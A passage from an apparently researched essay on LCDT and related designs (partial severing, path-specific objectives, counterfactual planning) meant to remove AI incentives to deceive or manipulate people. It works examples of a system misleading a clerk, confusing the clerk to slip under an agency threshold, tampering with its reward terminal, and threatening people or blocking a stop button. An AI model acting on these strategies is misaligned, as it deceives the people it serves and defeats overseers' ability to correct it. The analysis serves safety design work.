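A system's acts can also move a person across the threshold. Suppose a second clerk follows a report's recommendation 80% of the time, and recommendations to approve and to reject are equally common. MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives this clerk a score of 0.19 nats. If the system switches to confusing forms and the clerk follows only 60% of recommendations, the score falls to 0.02. With a threshold of 0.1, the clerk is then no longer marked as an agent.

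Whether LCDT gives the system a reason to do this depends on when the marks are set. Suppose a request deserves rejection, so an honest report recommends rejecting it and a misleading one recommends approval. As before, approval is worth 10 and misleading subtracts 1. Using the confusing forms subtracts 0.5.

If the designer fixes the marks before the decision, the system has no reason to confuse the clerk. Approval has a probability of 0.5 whatever the system does, so honesty scores 5, misleading scores 4, and the forms only subtract 0.5 from either score.

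The danger is greatest if the marks depend on the act under consideration. The procedure would then rescore the clerk for each possible act and sever the link only for acts that leave the clerk above the threshold. If the system uses the forms and misleads, the clerk is unmarked and approves 60% of the time, which is worth 6 − 1.5 = 4.5. That is still less than the 5 for honesty, because a confused clerk is also harder to steer. But the system could confuse the clerk less. If the clerk follows 71% of recommendations, the clerk scores 0.09 nats, just under the threshold, and misleading is worth 7.1 − 1.5 = 5.6. The system would therefore confuse the clerk just enough to remove the mark.

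The system couldn't lower the clerk's score by making the clerk do the opposite of what reports recommend, because MEG treats avoiding a goal the same as pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues justify this by saying that the score reflects how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident. To lower the score, the system has to make the clerk less predictable, which in practice may mean tired, distracted or overloaded.

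Marks that depend on the act would also discourage improvements. Collman imagined an LCDT system adjusting the parts of a simulation it is running, where a change that usually makes a part more useful sometimes turns it into an agent. If a part's score rose from 0.09 to 0.11, the system would cut its links to that part and assign no further value to directing it, so it would have a reason to keep its parts just under the threshold. Collman's own concern was that a system indifferent to its influence on agents can't be relied on to avoid creating them. He considered letting the system keep its links to certain other LCDT agents, in a fixed ranking, but doubted that this would help.

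Finally, the designer could recompute the marks before each new decision. Suppose the system chooses the forms today and writes the report tomorrow. Confusing the clerk today would remove the clerk's mark tomorrow, and the system could then gain by misleading the clerk. But the clerk is still marked today, so LCDT cuts the influence of today's choice on the clerk, as well as on the system's own later decisions. The system therefore expects no benefit from confusing forms and has no reason to give up 0.5 to use them.

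An LCDT system can still start a factory today if, according to its prior, it will probably continue the work tomorrow. But a similar plan to confuse the clerk today and mislead them tomorrow has no value for the system, because the clerk, unlike anything in the factory, is an agent on the causal path between the act and the result.

The clerk can still lose the mark by accident. If the confusing forms save the system 0.1, it will adopt them, since it ignores their effect on the clerk. The next day the clerk scores 0.02 and is unmarked. Misleading is now worth 6 − 1 = 5 and honesty 4, so the system misleads the clerk, although it did not adopt the forms to make that possible.

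Training could produce the same pattern. The system's actual average payoff for being honest with the unconfused clerk is 2, because that clerk approves only 20% of requests when the report recommends rejection. Confusing the clerk and then misleading them actually earns 4.5. If developers reward the total over both days, training will favour confusing and misleading the clerk, even though LCDT gives the system no reason to plan it. Williams and Carroll trained models that learned to manipulate users in a similar way, because training reinforced whatever had earned good feedback.

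A clerk's mark can change while the clerk stays the same. The original clerk's score reaches 0.1 nats when the system's prior probability of misleading is about 23%. If the system takes that prior from its own record, a long run of honest reports lowers the clerk's score until it loses the mark. The system then misleads until the score recovers, after which it becomes honest again. Over time, it settles into misleading in about 23% of its reports.

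The designer can prevent this by scoring the clerk as if both kinds of report were equally common, which gives 0.19 nats however the system has behaved. To correct for confusing forms in a similar way, the designer could borrow the default act from path-specific objectives and score each clerk as they would behave if the system had used the ordinary forms. A clerk who becomes less predictable only because the system changed the forms then keeps the mark.

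## Whether a yes-or-no threshold can be avoided

A change of a hundredth of a nat can remove the clerk's mark and switch the system from honest reports to misleading ones. An obvious remedy is to sever links by degrees, so that two nodes with nearly the same score get nearly the same treatment. None of the variants in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* does this. Besides LCDT[N], Shimi and Hubinger tried a version that also cuts the links between other agents, so it cannot predict how people work together. Another assumes that the other agents will do whatever is worst for the system. The calculations below about partial severing and doubtful marks are illustrations, not published results.

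### Severing a link by degrees

Suppose each node has a weight w between 0 and 1 that rises with its agency score. The system then plans as if the node's behaviour were a mixture:

P_w(h | a) = w × P*(h) + (1 − w) × P(h | do(a))

Here P*(h) is the fixed distribution that LCDT would give the node, and P(h | do(a)) is the node's real response to the act a. A weight of 1 gives LCDT, and a weight of 0 gives CDT.

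The clerk approves 90% of misleading reports and 40% of honest ones, and LCDT fixes the probability of approval at 0.5. Approval is again worth 10, and misleading the clerk subtracts 1. With w = 0.5, the system calculates a 0.7 probability of approval if it misleads and 0.45 if it is honest. Misleading scores 7 − 1 = 6 and honesty scores 4.5, so the system misleads the clerk. With w = 0.9, misleading scores 4.4 and honesty scores 4.9, so the system reports honestly.

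The fixed part of the mixture adds the same amount to both scores, so it cancels. What remains of the clerk's response is a difference of (1 − w) × 0.5 in the probability of approval. If approval is worth B, misleading wins when

(1 − w) × 0.5 × B > 1

| Value of approval (B) | The system misleads if w is below |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 |

The weight changes smoothly, but the system still has to send one report or the other, so its behaviour still switches at some weight, which now depends on the stakes. A clerk with a weight of 0.99 gets honest reports when approval is worth 100 and misleading ones when it is worth 1,000, although the clerk's degree of agency is the same. The system misleads at every weight below 1 if doing so has no downside for it.

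The stakes also grow with the number of people an act reaches. If one misleading report goes to a thousand such clerks and each approval is worth 10, the weight must be at least 0.9998.

Someone also has to choose how the weight rises with the score. The simplest choice is to divide the score by its maximum. When both kinds of report are equally common, the clerk scores 0.19 nats out of a possible 0.69, which gives a weight of 0.28. Misleading then beats honesty by 6.9 to 4.3. A working thermostat gets a weight of 1, so the system would completely ignore its influence on the thermostat but hardly ignore its influence on the clerk. A steeper curve could protect the clerk, but when approval is worth 1,000, the weight would have to reach 0.998 at a score of 0.19 nats. The system would then treat every node with a higher score almost as it would under an ordinary threshold.

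Smaller weights would be enough if the stakes were capped. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a cap for a different purpose, to discourage an agent from tampering with the sensor that counts its paperclips. If the agent gets no credit for more than, say, 5,000 paperclips per step, it gains little by faking an enormous count. Similarly, if an act could never gain more than 10 through the clerk's approval, a weight of 0.8 would be enough. But a cap doesn't help when misleading the clerk has no downside. The designer could add a penalty for misleading reports, but that requires a way of recognising them, which LCDT was meant to make unnecessary.

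### Where partial severing helps

Partial severing works best when little is at stake. If approval is worth 4, a weight of 0.5 keeps the reports honest, and the system can still count half of its influence on the clerk for other purposes.

A graded weighting can do better than both CDT and LCDT. Suppose the system could also ask a person to open a door, with the same numbers as in the earlier door example. Asking is worthwhile when (1 − w) × 0.8 × 10 > 1, so the weight w must be below 0.875. If the clerk and this person both have a weight of 0.85, the system asks the person to open the door and reports honestly to the clerk. A CDT system would also ask, but it would mislead the clerk. An LCDT system would report honestly but never ask.

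This depends on the payoffs, though. If approval were worth 20, the clerk would need a weight of at least 0.9, and at that weight the system would no longer ask for the door. The formula is based on the size of an influence and what it gains, and both honest requests and misleading reports count as influences.

Partial severing is more robust when the system has another way to get the same thing. Suppose an automatic checker approves 70% of honest reports, and its approval is worth as much as the clerk's. Using the checker scores 7 whatever the clerk's weight, w, and misleading the clerk scores 8 − 4w. A weight above 0.25 therefore makes the system use the checker. If approval is worth 1,000, the weight has to be about 0.5, not 0.998, because raising the value of approval also makes honest reporting more valuable.

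The fixed distribution no longer cancels in this comparison, so the system's prior over its own acts matters. The fixed probability of 0.5 assumes that the system misleads a fifth of the time. If the system expected to mislead four-fifths of the time, LCDT would fix the probability of approval at 0.8, and the clerk would seem more likely to approve than the checker. With approval worth 10, the system would then mislead the clerk at any weight below 0.8, just as it did without the checker.

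### Averaging over doubtful marks

If a designer believes that a node either is or isn't an agent but doesn't know which, the system could calculate each act's value with the node marked as an agent and again with it marked as a non-agent, then average the results.

Let p be the probability that the clerk is an agent. Misleading scores 4 if the clerk is marked and 8 if not, while honesty scores 5 and 4:

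- Misleading: 4p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 4p
- Honest: 5p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + p

These are the scores that partial severing gives with w = p. They match because expected utility is linear in the probability of approval, so averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the probabilities. The system therefore misleads the clerk unless it is at least 80% sure that the clerk is an agent. If approval is worth 1,000, the system has to be 99.8% sure.

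The cost rule gives almost the opposite result, since under it the designer may have to mark a node that has little more than a 1% chance of being an agent. Averaging differs because it uses the system's utility, which doesn't include the harm to a missed agent. The designer could add that harm to the utility function, but would then have to say how bad it is to mislead each person in each way, and a designer who could do that would have much less need for LCDT.

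With several nodes, averaging can also be less cautious than partial severing. Suppose the clerk passes a report to a manager, whose approval is worth 10, and the clerk's own approval is worth nothing. The manager approves 90% of the reports that the clerk approved and 40% of the others. Misleading the clerk then raises the chance of the manager's approval by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is worth 2.5.

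If the clerk and the manager each have a weight of 0.5, partial severing halves the influence twice. The gain falls to about 0.6, which is less than the loss of 1 from misleading the clerk, so the system is honest. Averaging counts the gain only if neither person is an agent. If whether one is an agent is independent of whether the other is, the probability that neither is an agent is one quarter, and the system is still honest. But both are people, so probably either both are agents or neither is. That raises the probability to one half and the gain to 1.25, so the system misleads the clerk.

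### Severing on any plausible marking

A more cautious rule cuts a link completely if any plausible way of marking agents would cut it. The designer might score each node against several possible targets, draw each person both as a single node and as many, and also apply Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test. A node that counted as an agent on any of these would get the full cut. The clerk would then get honest reports no matter how valuable approval was, as long as misleading reports took at least a little extra effort. The rule would also protect the shopper who makes a thousand purchases, because the purchases together score 5 nats even though each one scores almost nothing.

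This differs from having the system assume the worst about its own payoff. Suppose approval is worth 20. Misleading the clerk then scores 17 if the clerk is unmarked and 9 if marked, while honesty scores 8 and 10. The worst case is 9 for misleading and 8 for honesty, so a system that maximised its worst-case payoff would mislead the clerk.

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* rejects another pessimistic variant, in which the system expects the worst from other agents. Such a system would assume that the clerk never approves anything, so it would save the effort of filing a report. Shimi and Hubinger found that this variant is indifferent between its options when a human has to approve its choice, and expected its pessimism to make it uncompetitive.

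If the designer severs on any plausible marking, the errors accumulate. Suppose there are five markings, and each wrongly marks an independently chosen random tenth of the non-agents. Together, they wrongly mark about 41% of the non-agents. A plan that works through ten non-agents would then have only a 0.5% chance that none of the ten is wrongly marked, compared with 35% under a single marking. Markings that make the same mistakes would accumulate fewer errors, but they would also add less protection.

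The designer must also decide which markings are plausible. With a target of staying put, a lectern scores 0.69 nats, so a designer who accepted every target would mark it as an agent. That target is easy to rule out, but with a pricing program or a bacterium, the designer would again have to decide where to draw the line. Marking more nodes isn't always safer, because a system that ignores its influence on the clerk's decision to resign will adopt a report layout that drives the clerk out.

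### Naming what the system must not use

All of these rules start from a judgement about which nodes are agents. A designer can avoid that judgement by listing the variables that the system must not use as a means to its goal. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* calls a variable delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm on purpose.

The paper gives five reasons why a reward may be hard to write, and none of them is that the variable belongs to an agent:

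- There may be no right ranking of the variable's values, as with a person's political views.
- There may be a ranking that the designers don't trust themselves to describe.
- The system may be able to alter the mechanism that would penalise it.
- The law may forbid rewarding the outcome, as with deliberately moving a market price.
- The designers may want to keep roles separate, just as judges apply the law without considering the political consequences.

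If other people use the clerk's verdict to check the system's work, the verdict is delicate for the last reason. It would still be delicate if a program replaced the clerk, whereas under LCDT the node might then no longer be marked as an agent.

The system scores an act in three steps:

1. Choose a default act, and assume some policy for the system's later acts.
2. Work out what values the delicate variables would take if the system chose the default.
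3. Score each possible act with the delicate variables at those values, while everything else responds to the act.

In the paper's river example, the long path earns 1, and the short path earns 10 if nobody is standing on it. The modified system scores its plans as if the person will stay on the path, so pushing the person into the river doesn't raise a plan's score. When the researchers made the system act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average from 1 to 1.43.

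The paper suggests three ways to carry out the second step. The most principled is to simulate a trusted policy, such as always sending the clerk honest reports. The designer can also use a rule for how the variable usually changes, or hold it at its present value. With any of these methods, the result must not depend on anything the act affects, because the influence would then return by another route.

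The researchers tried all three methods in a simulated service that recommends articles. Users who click on an article become more loyal to the service, and all users grow more interested in the topics it shows them. The researchers treated users' tastes, but not their loyalty, as delicate, since a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. All three methods slowed the drift in tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Tastes still drifted, as they did even under random recommendations, because showing people a topic was enough to interest them in it.

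The method also shows why partial severing can leave an incentive in place. It relies on an earlier theorem that, in a graph with a single decision, an incentive to control a variable can exist only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves a related result that, under its definition of intention, a system can intentionally cause an outcome only if such a path runs through that outcome. Deleting the arrow removes the incentive however high the stakes are. A weight of 0.998 makes the influence smaller but leaves the path in place, so high enough stakes can always make the influence worth using.

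The designer still has to make a yes-or-no decision about whether each variable is delicate, which the paper calls a complicated ethical decision. The designer also has to name the right variable. If the designer protects the clerk's standards but not the clerk's verdicts, the system would have no reason to make the clerk more lenient, but it would still send misleading reports because they would get approval more often than honest ones.

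The choice of default act can also determine who receives the system's report, even when the report is honest either way. Suppose the automatic checker is available. If the default is an honest report, the clerk's approval is worth 4, so the system uses the checker, which is worth 7. If the default is a misleading report, the clerk's approval is worth 9, so the system sends the clerk an honest report instead.

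The calculation also requires a causal graph, and according to the paper, it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables. Beyond a single step, experiments can't measure the quantity that the system is supposed to maximise. For example, no experiment can show what the clerk would have decided after an honest report while everything else followed from a misleading one. A designer can calculate that quantity in a simulation or approximate it with further assumptions.

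### Planning in an edited world

Holtman gives the system two models. The system uses a "learning world" to represent how it interacts with its surroundings and learns from them. It then builds a "planning world" that differs from reality in ways the designer chose, finds the best action there, and performs it in the real world. In the comments on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Holtman pointed out that LCDT is a design of this kind, because its planning world lacks the links from the system's decision to other agents.

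His own designs don't require marking any node as an agent. The designer names a node, finds every path from the system's decisions through that node to its reward, and deletes or reroutes arrows until no such path is left. In the main example, people use an input terminal to correct the system's reward function whenever they discover a mistake. At first the reward is the number of paperclips made. A system that plans with an accurate model can make ten paperclips or use its actuators to enter a new function that gives a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at the next step, so it enters the new function. If people tried to stop it, fighting them would have the higher expected reward even with a 1% chance of winning.

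Holtman reroutes the arrows so that, in the planning world, the current reward function also determines all later rewards. Entering a new function then gains nothing and wastes a step that could have produced ten paperclips. Corrections still work, because the system makes a new plan at each step using whatever function the terminal is sending at that point.

The node that Holtman names is a digital signal arriving at the system's processor. Designers know where to find it because they built the connection. This helps when the rest of the planning world is machine-learned, since Holtman warns that such a model may be almost a black box apart from its sensor readings. A designer could name the clerk's verdict in the same way if it arrived as a signal. The clerk's beliefs would be much harder to find, as would the decisions of a bystander nobody had thought about. The main reason to want a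 reliable test for agents is that it would cover these people too.

Protecting a signal also doesn't protect the things around it. The paperclip system has no reason to change what the terminal sends, but it might take the terminal apart for scrap metal. Holtman's remedy is to put the terminal far from the factory and give the system metal and spare parts that are easier to get. A stop button raises a similar problem. If pressing the button has no effect in the planning world, the system has no direct reason to prevent it. But the design doesn't stop the system from using people as a means, so it might plan to threaten them into making paperclips, and predict that the threats will work better if it first blocks their access to the button. The system might also build a second machine that lacks its safety mechanisms, and Holtman says the general problem of stopping such machines is unsolved.

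In his comments on LCDT, Holtman suggested another way to edit the model that he found easier to picture. The designer keeps the arrows into a later decision node and cuts the arrows out of it. A new node then predicts the decision and takes over the original node's effects. In the clerk's case, the original node would still respond to a misleading report, but the system's payoff would depend on the new node's prediction of the verdict.

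The fresh node can make better predictions by using information about earlier events, such as how busy the clerk was that morning, but the designer has to check that the system's present decision can't affect those events. If the system can choose confusing forms in the morning and the fresh node uses the clerk's workload at noon, the system can influence the prediction through that workload. The designer also still has to choose which links to sever by deciding which nodes to replace.

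Limiting how far ahead the system plans requires no list. Holtman defines an agent that plans only N steps ahead but keeps acting indefinitely. It never starts a project whose benefits come only after those N steps, which makes its behaviour easier to oversee. If the clerk's verdict arrives after three steps and N is two, the system gains nothing from either misleading the clerk or being honest, so it files no report if that saves effort. Shimi and Hubinger object that nobody knows how to choose N, since a low value may make the system useless and a high one may allow deception. Holtman regards short horizons and LCDT as equally useful and equally imperfect ways to suppress deception.
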